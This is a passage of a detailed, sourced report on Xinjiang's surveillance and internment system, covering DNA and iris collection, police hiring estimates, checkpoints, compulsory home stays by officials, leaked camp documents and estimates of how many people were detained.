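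DNA is of little use at a gate because a laboratory has to process it, but police can use it to connect a trace of blood or saliva to a person or that person's family. If a cousin or an aunt is in the database, police can tell that the trace came from a relative and concentrate on that family. Chinese police say they use DNA databases to identify bodies and solve crimes, including terrorism and child trafficking. Activists told Wee that the authorities could use one to hunt down Uyghurs who resist. The evidence for this use in Xinjiang comes from what the police bought and what they could do with it, not from actual cases. In 2017, the police ministry's own researchers said that more complex searches for relatives did not work well because of how the national database was structured.

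### American machines and Uyghur samples

In September 2016 the Xinjiang police invited bids for 12 DNA sequencers and related equipment, in two tenders worth 80 million yuan, or about $11.6 million. Human Rights Watch showed the tender documents it could find to four DNA experts, who concluded that the police meant to profile very large numbers of people. Yves Moreau, a computational biologist at the University of Leuven, estimated that the equipment could handle up to 10,000 samples a day, according to CCAS's *China-Internal*, an Indian summary of Hong Kong press reports. At that rate, profiling 18.8 million people would take just over five years. Unless the police had other laboratories, health workers could have collected blood much faster than the police could analyze it.

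Some of the sequencers came from Thermo Fisher Scientific, a Massachusetts company. When Human Rights Watch wrote to it in 2017, Thermo Fisher replied that it could not monitor how customers used all its products. But Biometric Update reports that in November 2017 a Thermo Fisher researcher told a forensic science conference in China about two test kits the company had created in response to the police ministry. A third kit was for identifying the genotypes of Uyghurs, Tibetans and Hui, a mostly Chinese-speaking Muslim people.

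The police ministry also had help from Kenneth Kidd, a geneticist at Yale, who visited its researchers in Beijing in 2010. In 2014 Li Caixia, chief forensic physician of the ministry's forensic institute, began an 11-month stay in Kidd's laboratory and took DNA samples back to China. The ministry's researchers compared Uyghur DNA with samples from his laboratory to work out how to infer ethnicity from DNA. Their 2017 patent application describes the method as a way to learn where a suspect comes from. They also contributed data on 2,143 Uyghurs to a public database that Kidd ran. Kidd said he had thought the samples were for collaborative research and that he believed the Chinese scientists had obtained the donors' consent.

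Exposure had some effect. In February 2019 Thermo Fisher decided to stop selling sequencing equipment in Xinjiang (Meyer 2019, *Fortune*). The US government put iFlytek on a trade blacklist. In 2021 doubts about consent led the journal *Human Genetics* to retract a paper by police-affiliated researchers who had used DNA from nearly 38,000 men, including Uyghurs and Tibetans.

Mind Matters (2021) quotes a New York Times report from June 2021 that police in Xinjiang were still buying American DNA equipment. Moreau complained that he had found the evidence on Google before the companies did. Thermo Fisher had withdrawn only from Xinjiang, and China as a whole accounted for about a tenth of its $20.9 billion in revenue in 2017. Xinjiang officials once said its machines had "no substitutes in China," but Scientific American reports that the region's police had also bought four Chinese-made sequencers.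 By the time Thermo Fisher withdrew, health workers had completed three rounds of check-ups.

### A cost paid once

The three rounds cost 4.07 billion yuan, or about 76 yuan (roughly $11) per check-up. The money paid for electrocardiograms and ultrasounds as well as blood tests, so taking a drop of blood for the police must have added little to the cost. The figure does not include the cost of DNA profiling or the time of the officials who scanned irises at people's homes.

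Most of that work does not have to be repeated. A person's DNA never changes and their irises and fingerprints change very little, so one good sample can last a lifetime. Faces and voices change with age, but police can replace those samples when someone renews a document. After the first campaign, officials mainly have to add newcomers and children who turn 12, who must go to the police under the registration rule. Each later comparison takes little computing.

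Biometric records make it easier to identify people, but not to stop them or decide what to do with them. For faces, much of the initial collection had already been done in the rest of China. By 2017, national police databases held more than a billion faces.

### Tibet and the male family trees

Mass DNA collection outside Xinjiang did not begin as a copy of the Xinjiang program. Police in the central province of Henan started sampling men in 2014. In Tibet, collection began in Chamdo prefecture by June 2016, while Chen Quanguo was still in charge of the region. Police pricked people's fingers in homes, fields, monasteries and schools, and pressed the blood onto paper. Dirks estimates that by July 2022 they had between 919,282 and 1,206,962 samples, or a quarter to a third of Tibet's population. He collected 100 official reports, mostly from police social media accounts, and projected the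 rates in a few places onto the whole region. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on two counties in Chamdo, where the program seems to have been tested first.

Human Rights Watch (2022) concluded that Tibetans cannot decline to give samples, and cited an official report that police were taking blood from kindergarten children near Lhasa. Dirks, however, says it is unclear whether anyone has refused or what happened if they did.

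In late 2017 the police ministry extended Henan's method to the whole country. The method works only for men because it relies on the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son with few changes. Men descended from the same male ancestor therefore have nearly the same Y profile. Local police draw up family trees for men who share a surname and take blood from some of them. If an unknown man leaves blood at a crime scene and his Y profile matches a farmer's, he probably belongs to the farmer's paternal line. A Y profile cannot distinguish between two brothers, so the police can then go through the brothers, cousins and nephews on the family tree and do further tests on the most likely ones.

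*Genomic surveillance*, a report by researchers for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, estimates that the ministry sought blood from 5 to 10 percent of China's men, or 35 to 70 million people. With complete family trees, those samples could be enough to trace almost any of the country's 700 million men. Henan took two years to collect 5.3 million samples. Qian and colleagues found that by 2022 at least 25 of mainland China's 31 provinces and regions had built databases of this kind. The ministry's stated aims, quoted in *Genomic surveillance*, were to solve cases and to "manage and control society."

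Iris scanning has a clearer link to Xinjiang, which had the first region-wide database. The contractor for that database later won government contracts to build large ones elsewhere in China. In Qinghai, a province next to Tibet with a large Tibetan population, police may have scanned the irises of 1.2 to 1.5 million people between March 2019 and July 2022, according to Citizen Lab's *Mass Iris Scan Collection in Qinghai from 2019–2022* (2022). That is between a fifth and a quarter of the province's population.

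Police elsewhere in China can also pressure people to give samples. In 2016 a man who wanted a new ID card wrote online that officers would not issue it until he gave blood. When the human rights lawyer Wang Quanping objected to giving samples in 2014, the police did not take them, but turned his administrative case into a criminal one and held him for eight days. Police outside Xinjiang have not tried to sample everyone, however. Dirks suggests this is partly because local forces are overworked and short of resources. Xinjiang, by contrast, sent more than 36,400 health workers into its pastures and mountains for its first round of check-ups.

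## Checkpoints, police hiring and officials in homes

Iris scanners can identify people only if they stop to be scanned, and in Xinjiang tens of thousands of police, most of them newly hired, worked full-time to make people stop. They worked mainly from convenience police stations, the street-corner posts that Chen Quanguo had introduced in Tibet. The authorities also relied on neighbors to watch one another and on civil servants from the cities, who went to stay in farmers' homes.

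### A police post every few hundred meters

According to Zenz's 2018 written testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs*, the dense centers of Urumqi and Kashgar had a police station every 300 to 500 meters. Asanali, a former Urumqi resident who spoke to Amnesty International, remembered one every 200 to 300 meters and saw five or six go up within a kilometer or two on a single street.

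The usual estimates of the number of police stations are based on a trade article about heating and cooling equipment for 7,300 of them. In their Jamestown Foundation article on Chen, Zenz and Leibold allowed for later construction and estimated 7,500. Byler gives at least 7,700 in *The Xinjiang Data Police*. All three figures work out to about one station for every 3,000 residents. Some districts had far more per resident. Qidaowan, the Urumqi precinct where officers scanned 2,057 phones in a week, had 40 stations for about 30,000 people, or one for every 750.

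Most stations were bulletproof concrete buildings, some decorated in a local ethnic style. People could charge their phones there, use the wifi or get basic medical help. Police reports in The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China’s Uyghur Minority* (2021) show that staff also ran Physicals for All check-ups at the stations and residents complained about the hygiene.

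Zenz and Leibold (2017) report in *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State* that Chen wanted officers to respond to any sign of trouble in under a minute. If stations are 500 meters apart along a street, nobody between them is more than 250 meters from one, a distance an officer who set off at once could just about run in that time. A camera might alert police sooner, but an officer still has to be close enough to get there.

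Each station had a quota of six to 30 staff. Aksu prefecture set the quota at 20 to 30, depending on whether the station had one, two or three floors. Hotan prefecture assigned six officers to each of its 1,130 stations, who worked 12-hour shifts in groups of three. Hotan therefore needed 6,780 officers to keep 3,390 on duty, before allowing for days off.

Kunsulu, another of Amnesty International's interviewees, described what happened inside. Visitors walked through a metal detector and scanned their ID cards, and a machine checked their faces. A glass wall divided the room, and anyone with a problem went to the other side for questioning. One former resident who was flagged at a checkpoint could not board a bus or enter a hospital afterward.

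Officers on the street could also use face recognition on their phones. The Intercept published a screenshot in which the software lists five possible matches for a man's face and rates the best at 95.58 percent. The officer had to decide whether this match was correct. The on-screen instructions were to arrest the man immediately if it was, and otherwise to collect his information.

ID gates could get people into trouble even if they did not go through. Three students wanted to attend the funeral of a friend's father at an Urumqi mosque. They would have had to scan their cards to enter and were afraid the gate would alert the police, so they waited outside, deciding what to do. Police questioned them and held them for hours, and they ended up on a watch list at their school.

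The checks fell mostly on Turkic Muslims. Witnesses, including two who had worked at checkpoints, told Amnesty International that Han people either bypassed the checkpoints or walked through without a search. Dariga, a former resident, said everyone had to swipe a card at malls and hospitals, but only Muslims had to on the street. Assistant police ordered Kunsulu off a bus after an ID card showed that Kunsulu was Kazakh, while Han passengers stayed in their seats. Sorting people this way required no software and spared the police from checking roughly half the population.

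The 2,057 phone scans in Qidaowan come to only about seven a day for each station, but they were unevenly spread. In August 2017 Urumqi police reported complaints from people whose phones they had inspected more than three times, and an October report mentioned people stopped three times in one night. Officers worried that the checks were turning residents against them.

An app could search phones on the same scale as police officers without anyone being stopped. Human Rights Watch counted nearly 11 million searches by the compulsory Jingwang Weishi app, or about 80 a week for every 1,000 people in Urumqi, a city of 3.5 million. Officers in Qidaowan, with 40 police stations and a set of scanning devices, made about 69 searches a week for every 1,000 people. But people can delete an app or leave their phone at home, so the police still had to stop them. In *Navigating Xinjiang's security checkpoints*,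 Byler describes watching officers compare a phone's registration with its owner's ID card and look for alerts from the monitoring app.

### Counting police from job adverts

Xinjiang does not publish the size of its police force, but it has advertised government jobs online since 2006. Zenz and Leibold collected the security adverts from hundreds of regional websites. An advert usually gives the number and type of posts and any requirements for education, residence or ethnicity. The researchers compared the ID numbers of posts to avoid double counting, and excluded posts that employers re-advertised after failing to fill them. For the Jamestown Foundation article, they also excluded adverts for fewer than 50 posts. The full study, *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold, 2019), appeared in *The China Quarterly*, and Zenz included long excerpts in his testimony.

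They found 100,680 security posts advertised in Chen's first 12 months, 13 times the yearly average for 2009 to 2015. (Their first count, in 2017, was just over 90,000.) The region had advertised 64,505 in the ten years before Chen arrived. About 86 percent of the new posts were for assistant police, contract staff with low entry requirements who patrol and run checkpoints under regular officers. Other provinces were also hiring assistants, but on a much smaller scale. From January to September 2017, Xinjiang advertised about 40 times as many assistant police jobs per head as Guangdong or Fujian, two wealthy coastal provinces. Zenz warns that such scattered adverts are hard to count accurately.

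Where the police hired also changed. In 2012, when Xinjiang was trying to put an officer in every village, 71 percent of the posts at its small village and neighborhood police stations were in areas where at least 40 percent of residents were Uyghur. Under Chen, such areas got only 35.5 percent of security posts, though Uyghurs made up nearly 48 percent of the region's population. One reason may be that the Uyghur south had already received many officers. But the pattern also suggests Chen wanted police everywhere, including in places with little history of violence.

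To estimate the total, Zenz and Leibold assumed that Xinjiang had 21,480 police in 2007, or three-quarters of the national average per head. They also assumed that the region filled 75 percent of the police posts it advertised from 2008 to August 2017, which added about 105,000 people. They then subtracted 3 percent a year for deaths, retirements and other departures. The result was 112,886 police, or 478 for every 100,000 residents.

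They estimated that China as a whole had 2.625 million police, or 212 per 100,000 people. These figures are inconsistent. China had about 1.39 billion people in 2017, so 2.625 million police would be about 189 per 100,000. Xinjiang would then have had 2.5 times the national rate, not 2.3 times as Zenz states. If the rate of 212 is correct, China had about 2.9 million police.

The assumption that Xinjiang filled 75 percent of its posts matters more. The researchers call it conservative, and the region did usually fill more than 80 percent of its regular police posts. But in the Jamestown Foundation article's samples of assistant police hiring, it filled 86 percent of posts in 2016, 63 percent in 2017, and 70 percent over both years. Repeating the calculation with those rates gives a fairly wide range of results.

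| Share of advertised posts filled | Police in Xinjiang, 2017 | Police per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | about 97,000 | about 410 |
| 70% | about 106,000 | about 450 |
| 75% (Zenz and Leibold) | 112,886 | 478 |
| 86% | about 127,000 | about 540 |

Even the lowest figure is about twice the national level, so the finding that Xinjiang had unusually many police holds. The comparison with East Germany is less certain. Zenz writes that Xinjiang had very likely overtaken East Germany, which had about 453 regular police per 100,000 people in 1989, but this is wrong if Xinjiang filled 70 percent of its posts or fewer. The comparison also leaves out the Stasi, the East German secret police who did much of the spying, because China keeps the size of its own equivalent secret. Zenz says the figures cannot be used to compare how closely the two states watched people.

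The estimate leaves out forces that may be as large as those it counts. The People's Armed Police also patrolled streets and ran checkpoints in Xinjiang. A 2013 BBC article put its strength there at 70,000, which would add about 300 per 100,000 residents. Anecdotal accounts put it at 200,000, which would add about 850. Carrdus (2023), in *Policing East Turkistan*, an explainer for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, considers 200,000 feasible, reasoning that the region has at least seven detachments of up to 30,000 troops each. But Carrdus also compares these detachments to army regiments, which normally have a few thousand soldiers at most.

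### Uyghurs hired to watch Uyghurs

Most assistant police jobs required only a middle or high school education. In 2017 they paid an average of about 4,700 yuan (roughly $700) a month, about 50 percent more than a typical job in a small private business. In Kashgar prefecture, an assistant could earn the average annual disposable income per person, 11,273 yuan, in less than three months. Many Uyghurs applied. In three hiring drives there in 2015 and 2016, they made up 83 percent of those hired, though Zenz and Leibold do not claim these drives were typical.

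People joined the police for reasons besides pay. Researchers in contact with local people told Zenz that some recruits thought the job would protect them from persecution. Under Chen, Uyghurs in the southern villages could not easily get a permit to live or work in a city, and joining the police was one way to leave.

The hiring also served an economic purpose. The new security measures were driving companies out of business, and Xinjiang's larger private companies added only 38,000 jobs between 2014 and 2015. Zenz and Leibold argue that paying poor Uyghurs to police other Uyghurs gave the state more guards while providing potential troublemakers with a wage. If they are right, some of the posts may have existed partly to provide employment, so the size of the police force may overstate how many people the work required.

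Job adverts listed patrols, often in 24-hour shifts, and checkpoint duty. Assistants had no power of arrest, according to Carrdus, but their uniforms looked much like regular officers'. Much of their pay came from bonuses that they lost if they missed their targets. Zenz's informants said that pressure and constant overtime caused health and social problems among the police.

Baimurat, a Kazakh graduate who could not find steady work, answered one of these adverts in Qitai county around December 2016. Byler later interviewed him in exile. Because he had a degree and spoke good Chinese, he received the top rate of nearly 6,000 yuan a month. After several weeks of military-style training, he monitored dozens of camera views from a convenience police station, using a joystick to zoom in on faces. Supervisors in a command center watched him through other cameras, and he said that he and his colleagues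 would be punished if they stopped looking.

In mid-2017 he and his colleagues began stopping cars and pedestrians who looked suspicious, which they understood to mean Muslims. They plugged the phones of people they stopped into scanners. A scan took less than two minutes and could show that someone had used WhatsApp, traveled to Kazakhstan or worn an Islamic veil. Each scanner cost $2,000 to $3,000, about two or three months of Baimurat's pay, but needed an officer to stop people and operate it.

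Baimurat began to regret the job when he learned that the people he was helping to detain were going to a camp. A coworker gave a Uyghur detainee a cigarette in view of a camera. An officer took the coworker away, and Baimurat never saw him again. Supervisors told the assistants that they could not quit. In mid-2018 Baimurat escaped to Kazakhstan, where he was a citizen.

Several of Zenz's sources also said that assistants from minority groups faced threats of detention if they tried to resign. An assistant policeman in Kizilsu, a mainly Kyrgyz and Uyghur prefecture, wrote on a legal advice website that he wanted to leave but his superior had threatened to send him to a camp. The page no longer works. These accounts come from different places and agree, so the threats were probably real, but they don't establish how often superiors made them or carried them out. Police who cannot resign can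 be kept on for less money, but they have little reason to do the job well.

### A thousand people for 160,000 cameras

By 2016 Urumqi had more than 160,000 security cameras and 1,000 staff to watch them around the clock. If those staff worked in three eight-hour shifts, about 333 were on duty at any time, with 480 cameras each. Nobody can follow that many at once. If each person could follow 20, a shift could watch about 6,700 cameras, or 4 percent of the total, and the city would have needed 24,000 staff to watch them all live.

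Officers like Baimurat, watching screens in the convenience police stations, would have raised that share somewhat. But most of the video could have been useful only if software picked out a face or a license plate, or if police went back to it later, knowing what they were looking for. Watching video was therefore the task for which the system had the fewest people relative to the work available.

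In the region's 2018 work report, officials claimed that guards and cameras together provided coverage "without any chinks, blind spots, or blank spaces." Zenz and Leibold think this overstated what digital policing could do at the time. Visitors in 2017 and early 2018 told them about large numbers of unarmed assistants who watched the video feeds, patrolled, checked IDs and searched phones by hand.

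### Grid staff and ten-household groups

Urumqi had divided its 875 communities into 6,281 grids of about 560 people each. Zenz estimates that 86,000 people helped manage them, or about 14 per grid and one for every 41 residents. His sources are an investment report on Xinjiang's security industry and an article in the journal of the city's party school. The estimate includes regular police, assistants and volunteers in red armbands, so adding it to the police figures would count many people twice. The volunteers may also have worked only a few hours a week. Even so, the estimate for this one city is not far below the number of police Zenz and Leibold estimated for the whole region.

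Grid leaders organized patrols. They also worked with the police and the leaders of "ten-family joint defense" groups to gather intelligence on "enemies" and local society, according to Qu's *Extending Grassroots Power and Mobilizing the People*. These groups were the smallest unit of the system. Radio Free Asia's *Report documents extensive grassroots policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang* describes how the authorities split each grid into units of ten households, and how the party's neighborhood committee took over the "management and control" of people after they left the camps.

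According to Carrdus, grid staff are usually local volunteers who are each responsible for about ten households and can visit and search homes almost at will. This seems to describe the ten-household groups better than the grids, which were much larger in Urumqi. Volunteers recorded in the IJOP's phone app whether people drank, smoked or prayed and whether they had connections abroad. Neighbors already know who lives next door and who has stopped coming to the shop, and using them costs the state little or nothing.

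Police sent their superiors large numbers of reports on the results. Qidaowan's officers submitted 237 intelligence reports in the week that they found no suspects. Police in Weihuliang, another part of Urumqi, registered 605 people from southern Xinjiang in a single week and investigated 383 of them, along with the people they lived with.

Officials also wanted to know what people felt. At weekly flag-raising ceremonies, residents sang or swore loyalty to the party while police, neighbors and employers watched. The Intercept found that observers recorded who attended and how enthusiastic they seemed, and recommended sending some residents to the camps. Officials could have used face recognition to take attendance, but in 2018 they depended on people to judge whether someone's patriotism looked sincere.

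### Officials who came to stay

In 2014 Chen's predecessor began sending 200,000 officials, in rotation, to live in Xinjiang's villages. In October 2016 Chen added a campaign called "Becoming Family," which paired mostly Han officials with Turkic Muslim households. The officials called themselves "relatives." At first about 110,000 of them visited families in southern Xinjiang every two months, according to Human Rights Watch (2018). In December 2017 the authorities sent more than a million to spend a week in people's homes, mainly in the countryside. From early 2018 the officials had to stay for at least five days every two months.

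The China Project's *People’s Daily on forced homestays in Xinjiang* (2018) quotes official figures showing that by September 2018, 1.1 million officials had paired up with more than 1.69 million residents and made over 49 million visits. This averages about 45 visits for each official and 29 for each resident. The government departments that reported these visits had a strong incentive to report high numbers. But former officials and residents describe the same program, so the large numbers are not just propaganda.

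At five days every two months, 1.1 million officials would spend 33 million days a year in people's homes, about as much work as 130,000 full-time employees do in a year. On paper, that is more labor than the entire police force that Zenz and Leibold estimated. The stays took less time from officials' regular jobs where they could keep working during the day. In Wensu county, in Aksu, officials worked at the office and then took their bedding to a villager's house for the night. But Wensu required at least eight days a month, and families in one prefecture had to accept visitors for up to 14.

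Former local officials told Amnesty International how they decided which families to watch most closely. One of them, Aiman, describes three categories of household in Amnesty's *In-person surveillance by local government officials*. "Trusted" families were normally those of government officials, "targeted" families usually had someone in a camp, and everyone else was "ordinary." An official had to sleep in each targeted home three times a week. The Xinjiang Documentation Project's *The “Jieqin” Campaign*, a summary of Chinese academic work on the program, lists other priority groups, including religious people, migrants and the poor.

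The government says the visits help ethnic groups to understand one another. Chinese scholars also defend them as a way to reduce poverty and improve local government. Visitors did provide some real help, such as sweeping yards, planting seedlings and assisting with benefit claims, and they paid 20 to 50 yuan a day for food and lodging. They also taught Mandarin, lectured on Xi Jinping's ideas and took their hosts to flag-raising ceremonies. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse, and other organizations have reported sexual violence during the stays.

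### What visitors could learn

*Violent Paternalism* (Byler, 2018) describes how officials visited homes to try to find out what people believed, which records of electricity use and phone calls cannot show. It draws on interviews and on a manual that visitors used in Kashgar prefecture. The manual, which was briefly available online, advised visitors to be warm, to bring candy for the children and not to start lecturing right away, so that the family would lower its guard.

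The manual also had a checklist. Visitors had to note whether the family seemed flustered or evasive on their arrival, whether religious objects hung on the walls, and whether people watched discs instead of television. They asked about relatives abroad and about mosques outside the village. If the adults' answers seemed incomplete, the visitors questioned the children.

Officials could also test the people they visited. They might offer a man a beer or a cigarette, or hold out a hand to someone of the opposite sex, and watch for a flinch. They might also bring ground meat, suggest making dumplings together, and see whether anyone asked what kind of meat it was. They wrote down what they saw, filled in forms for the security databases, and recommended who could stay at home and who should go to a camp.

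Some home visits revealed facts that were already in police databases but that the police had not connected. Local staff seem to have learned of them only because of the visits. In Urumqi, a community worker visiting a Uyghur mother took down her details. When the community police looked her up, they found that officers in her hometown had arrested her in September 2017 over a chat program on her phone. Another visit revealed that police in Tianshan district had detained a man's mother for covering her face.

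Officials also used home visits to collect data for machines. Mehmet, a former official, told Amnesty International that he visited houses with assistant police who carried a portable computer and a device for searching phones. He also had paper for taking fingerprints and a "family visit phone" for photographing the household and recording voices. Because many Kazakhs lived in his town, he had a separate list of Kazakh cultural material to look for. People could be sent to a camp for having forbidden items.

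The visitors' judgments of loyalty were probably much less reliable than the facts they collected. Children in the villages learned to shout "I love China" as soon as they saw the visitors coming. Uyghurs told Byler that they would never trust such an official, but would act friendly in case he reported them. A man who drank the beer might have been devout and frightened rather than secular. But the visits made people hide their religion even at home, and officials may have cared more about that than about what people believed.

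### Tired officials

Byler interviewed about a dozen people connected with the program around 2018, including officials and their relatives. Those who had moved to Xinjiang in the previous two decades were mostly proud of the work. A young man from Guangdong said the visits had made the villages safe and that he was no longer afraid to enter them. People who had grown up in the region found the villages uncomfortable and the work boring, and they missed their families.

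The long postings were the hardest. The first wave required officials to spend a year or more in a village, and one of them got ten days' leave every 90 days. The daughter of a manager at a state-owned company told Byler that her father slept no more than six hours a night during his 90-day stays. He worked in a team of eight to ten and visited every household in the village, then had to enter his assessments and attend meetings. He had lost ten pounds when she last saw him. Two interviewees said that they or their friends would have lost their jobs if they had refused, while those who completed a tour could expect a promotion.

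A dozen interviews cannot show how a million officials felt, and people talking to a foreign researcher may have wanted to seem reluctant. But the authorities clearly did not trust the visitors to do the work unsupervised. Departments graded their home-stay activities as outstanding, pass or fail, and the grade affected officials' careers. The Xinjiang Documentation Project notes that visitors had to produce group photos, records of their visits and written reflections. Between stays, they had to contact their "relatives" every day by phone or on WeChat.

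These people included doctors, editors and managers, whose usual work had to wait or fall to colleagues while they were in the villages. More officials had to check on them. Mehmet said inspectors came to the houses in the middle of the night to make sure the visitors were sleeping there.

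## Internment camps and prisons

Home visitors, checkpoint officers and the IJOP all supplied names for the political education camps. The government calls them training centers and has compared them to boarding schools. From 2017 Xinjiang's courts also sent hundreds of thousands of people to ordinary prisons, and many are still there.

The most useful leaked documents on the camps are a 2017 manual for running them, a table of detainees known as the Karakax List, and the Xinjiang Police Files, which a hacker took from police computers in two counties.

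### Reasons for detention

Karakax is a county of about 650,000 people in Hotan prefecture, nearly all of them Uyghur. Officials there used a 137-page list to decide which detainees to release. In *The Karakax List*, Zenz (2020) counts 311 detainees whose cases officials reviewed, while Human Rights Watch (2020) counts 331. The list has no stamp, date or signature, so Zenz checked it against other leaked files and government websites. He matched the names and ID numbers of 337 of the detainees, relatives and neighbors in it. All the detainees under review had relatives who had gone abroad and not come back, so they were not typical of the county.

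Zenz found 484 people on the list, including relatives, who had spent time in a camp. The most common reason was breaking the birth control rules. Officials described 116 people as "untrustworthy" and gave no other real reason for 88 of them. Most of these people were of a suspect age, such as "born in the 1980s or after." One man drove a long-distance taxi, so he was often away and talked to many people. Other detainees had applied for a passport but never traveled. Human Rights Watch quotes entries such as "His wife wore veils" and "He prayed after each meal."

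An IJOP flag was a less common reason for internment in Karakax than religion, foreign connections or an earlier detention. The platform played a larger part in Konasheher, a county near Kashgar. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) reports that it had recommended just over 10,000 of the county's roughly 23,400 detained adults, fewer than half, for detention or a closer look.

Many of the other names came from meetings. The teams of officials living in the villages visited homes during the day and met every evening to go over what they had learned. In Hotan prefecture each official was responsible for 40 households. A team in Uqturpan county reported that it had sent 54 "untrustworthy" people to a camp as a result of its meetings. During 2017, the number of people in camps from one village of 154 households in Lop county rose from 6 to 21, or about one for every seven households.

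Ninety percent of the camp detainees on the Karakax List were men. Of the detainees whose entry date is listed, 44 percent entered a camp between April and June 2017, and another wave followed in spring 2018.

### Arrival

In a speech in May 2017, Chen Quanguo criticized police in one prefecture for being too gentle. He wanted officers to treat detainees like serious criminals, with handcuffs, blindfolds and, if necessary, leg shackles. Police in Ili prefecture wrote this into their plans that August and forbade officers to use hoods that left part of a detainee's face showing. Zenz could find no such rule on government websites in other provinces, even for gang members.

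Omir Bekali's experience fits these orders. Five officers came for him in two cars when he arrived from Kazakhstan to visit his family. They handcuffed him, put a black hood over his head and told him they did this to everyone. He then shared a detention center cell with 13 young Uyghur men, all in shackles.

New arrivals at a camp in Konasheher went through a body search and a health check. Staff then questioned them and read them the camp rules.

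### The manual

Zhu Hailun, Xinjiang's top security official, approved the nine-page manual for the camps in November 2017. *A Xinjiang scholar's close reading of the China Cables* (Byler, 2019) goes through its 25 main points. Staff had to prevent escapes, attacks on staff and "abnormal deaths." Dormitory, corridor and floor doors had to be double-locked. The manual also required video surveillance and alarms, and guards had to watch for escapes even during toilet breaks and baths.

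Staff gave detainees points for their "ideological transformation," their studies and their obedience. The scores affected whether detainees could speak to their families and when they could leave. According to ICIJ, the manual also divided detainees into three security levels and included lessons in manners, which covered making friends and changing clothes regularly. Byler told ICIJ that these lessons came from a common belief among Han Chinese that Uyghurs are backward.

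Under the manual, detainees were to get a phone call to relatives every week and a video call every month. In Konasheher they could have a ten-minute video call every ten days. One guard recorded the conversation, and the camp briefed the family's village committee the day before. When relatives of a Kazakh farmer named Adilbek visited him in person, guards told him not to cry. They took off his hood and handcuffs and put down their clubs before the family could see them.

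### The Xinjiang Police Files

The hacker gave Zenz tens of thousands of files from Konasheher and Tekes, a county in the north. They include speeches, staff lists, instructions for guards and more than 5,000 photographs of people police had brought in. Zenz confirmed that 2,884 of these people were in detention. The youngest was a girl police detained at 14 and photographed almost six months later, when she was still 14. The oldest was 73.

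Zenz works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an anti-communist organization in Washington, so his checks on the files matter. He found that the ID numbers of 209 of the people photographed also appear in other sources. Satellite images of one Konasheher camp show four buildings with four floors each, which match the posts on the camp's staff list. Thirteen news organizations also checked the files themselves, and *Der Spiegel* located the Tekes detention center from a photograph taken inside its walls. Zenz accepts that someone could plant false files to discredit researchers, but argues that only the Chinese government could have produced this many.

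This is convincing for the photographs and staff lists, which would be very hard to fake in such numbers. The speeches are easier to doubt because they are plain Word documents with no official formatting, but official reports confirm that Chen gave one of them on the date and occasion stated.

The instructions for guards contradict the government's comparison of the camps to boarding schools. Guards in the watchtowers of a Konasheher camp had sniper rifles and machine guns. If escaping detainees ignored an order to stop, police could fire a warning shot and were then to shoot them dead. In a list of police at the Tekes camp, only officers with Han names carry guns, while those with minority names have batons, shields or U-shaped forks. The orders do not show whether guards ever shot anyone, and no former detainee has described a successful escape.

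Photographs of a drill in Tekes show officers hooding and shackling a detainee. Four minutes after entering the room, they are questioning him in a "tiger chair," which holds a prisoner's arms and legs in place.

Former detainees describe starvation rations, although the written rules called for enough food and medical care. Erbaqyt Otarbai, a Kazakh who was in a camp in Tacheng prefecture, said guards beat people with wooden clubs about 1.5 meters long until they could barely sit. The Tekes photographs show guards holding clubs much larger than police batons. Mihrigul Tursun told a US commission that she saw nine women die in detention.

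Some of the most extreme accounts come from Sayragul Sauytbay. Officials moved her from her school to teach Kazakh detainees in a camp that held 2,500 people, according to The New York Review of Books. She later said guards made prisoners sit on a chair of nails. The leaked files do not confirm this claim, but they support the accounts of clubs, hoods and shackles.

### Getting out

The manual set a minimum stay of one year, though some people left sooner. Release required several levels of approval, and officials had to check the IJOP for new problems with the detainee or the family. The Karakax List shows how officials made these decisions. For each detainee, it records which relatives, neighbors and friends were in detention and how the person had learned about religion. Having a brother in a camp counted against the detainee, while having relatives who cooperated with the neighborhood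 committee improved the chance of release.

About 74 percent of the 311 detainees were approved for release, and another 13 percent only had to finish their first year. Most of the others had to continue "studying." The share approved for release is high partly because the list dates from the first half of 2019, when fences were already coming down at the county's camps.

Officials often changed their decisions. In one case they recommended sending a person home because the family was behaving well, but someone overruled them because the family's relationships were "complicated." Officials later recommended release again for the same reason, and someone overruled them again. Zenz found 11 cases in which officials overturned a decision to release someone.

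People released from the camps usually remained under looser control. The manual provided for another three to six months of job training, followed by work. Officials had to keep former detainees in their "line of sight" for a year. Of the 230 people the Karakax officials decided to release, 38 were to work in an industrial park. One other person could work there but was "not permitted to graduate." Nearly all the former detainees who spoke to Amnesty International had to stay in their homes or neighborhoods for several months and needed written permission to go anywhere else. One of them, Ibrahim, said a camera was installed outside his house after his release.

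### How many people

No outsider knows how many people the camps held. The figure of one million became widely known in August 2018, when it came up at a meeting of a United Nations committee on racial discrimination. It goes back to two estimates, which the China researcher Jessica Batke examined in early 2019 in *Where did the one million figure for detentions in Xinjiang’s camps come from?*

One estimate of the number of people detained came from Chinese Human Rights Defenders, a group based in Washington. It interviewed eight Uyghurs from eight villages in southern Xinjiang, who estimated that 8 to 20 percent of people in their villages had been detained, an average of 12.8 percent. The group rounded this down to 10 percent and applied it to all of the region's roughly 11 million Uyghurs, which gave 1.1 million. Only 660,000 of these were in the south, where the interviewees lived. The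 other 440,000 depend on the assumption that the detention rate was the same in the north.

Zenz based the other estimate on a table that listed about 892,000 detainees in 68 counties in spring 2018. Istiqlal, a Uyghur exile media organization in Turkey, published the table and said it came from Chinese security officials. Several large cities were missing, so Zenz assumed that 10 percent of the minority population was in detention where Muslims were the majority and 5 percent elsewhere. This gave a total of 1.06 million. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *More than 1 million Muslims are detained in China* (2019) quotes his warning that the result depended on "the supposed validity of the stated sources."

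Both estimates are weak. One is based on a sample of only eight people, and the other on a leaked table that nobody has verified. Batke adds that it is often unclear whether such figures cover the people in camps at one time or everyone who had ever been in one. She considers the estimates credible but imprecise.

In *Misinformation in Xinjiang* (2020), an interview by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, the writer Ajit Singh objects that Chinese Human Rights Defenders receives money from the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds. He also says, correctly, that Western reports presented the figure of a million as a UN finding, when an American member of the committee had only cited it. The funding is a reason to check the group's work, but it does not show that its figure is wrong.

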